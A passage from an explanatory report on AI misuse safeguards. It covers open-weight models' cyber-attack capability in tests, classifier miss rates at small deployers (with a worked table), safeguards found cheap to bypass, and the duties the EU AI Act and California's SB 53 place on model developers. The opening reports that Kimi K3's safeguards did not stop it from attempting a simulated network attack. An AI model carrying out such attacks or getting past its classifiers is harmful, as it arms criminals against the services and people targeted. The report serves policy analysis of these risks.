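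Kimi K3 did better on easier targets. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where it completed 17 steps on average and the whole attack once in ten tries. The network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access.

The difference in ability between open-weight and closed models is also shrinking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release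 five months earlier.

So far, this hasn't led to a visible wave of attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. That is a short time, and a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Someone who runs the model privately also leaves no logs for the model's developer. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but little evidence about whether ordinary crime is slowly rising.

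Small deployers probably matter most for ordinary crime, since nearly any recent model can write a convincing scam. Each may attract few attackers, but together they can face as many as a large laboratory does. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, a laboratory that receives a billion requests a month faces 10,000 attacks, and the same number is spread across 1,000 small services that each receive a million requests. Piet and colleagues measured a miss rate of 0.2% before nine months without retraining and 5.5% after. At those rates, a laboratory with a current classifier would miss 20 attacks a month, while the small services with outdated classifiers would miss 550.

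| | One large service | 1,000 small services |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks a month | 20 | 550 |
| Successful attacks a month per company | 20 | About 0.6 |

Each small company would let through about one attack every two months, and few of them would notice. Together they would let through more than 27 times as many as the laboratory. If attackers learned that small services were easier to attack and moved to them, the total would be even higher.

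Companies that build on a laboratory's hosted model are in a better position because they inherit its classifiers. How much that helps depends on the laboratory, since the safeguards on two of the four frontier models in FAR.AI's tests were cheap to bypass. A small company that chooses a well-guarded model gets protection against biological and cyber misuse that it could not build itself, but it may still need its own check for fraud or for abuse specific to its product.

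Deployers are most likely to fall behind if they run a capable open-weight model for the public without a laboratory's support or anyone assigned to maintain the classifier. A fine-tuner that serves a weak model to a few hundred known customers has much less reason to worry.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 put their safety duties for advanced models mainly on the companies that train them. Neither explicitly requires every deployer to run a safety classifier.

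The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act let the European Commission start fining providers in August 2026.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and the code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one option. They also promise to review their safety framework at least once a year and, in most cases, to update their reports on their most capable models every six months. A signatory that relied on a classifier and let it become outdated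 would have trouble keeping these promises, although the code sets no maximum miss rate.

The Act calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply, and the code lets small signatories ask the Commission's AI Office for support. A small firm that trains a model with systemic risk must still reduce that risk. Few small firms will train one, because 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, cost about $20 million at the processor speed and price used in the yearly budget.

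A fine-tuner can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the fine-tuner would have to spend

(10²⁵ ÷ 3) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2.95 ≈ $6.8 million.

The two-person fine-tuner earns $200,000 a year, so it won't reach that threshold. It could reach the threshold for a much smaller model, such as one trained with 10²³ operations, where a third of the training compute would cost about $68,000. But the provider of a model without systemic risk mainly has to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It has no general duty to keep a classifier working.

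Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers an ordinary chatbot in the EU has to make clear that users are talking to a machine. The Act sets accuracy and robustness standards for high-risk uses such as hiring, but most chatbots fall outside those uses.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting their own later fine-tuning. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so even a classifier's complete failure to detect romance scams would fall outside the definition.

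This leaves three groups with no specific duty under either law to run a classifier or check that it still works: companies that host other developers' open-weight models for ordinary uses, nearly all small fine-tuners, and people who download a model for their own use. Criminal and liability laws still apply to them, but mostly after harm has happened. The original developer may have duties under the AI Act, but it can't update copies that other people run.

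Publishing rules could fill a small part of this gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" for each model. Anyone who significantly modified a model would have to repeat its safety tests and could not copy the original card word for word. A fine-tuner who followed this rule would at least find out whether the training had damaged the model's refusals. The proposal is voluntary, and because the tests measure the model at release, a deployer would still have to test its classifier against later attacks.
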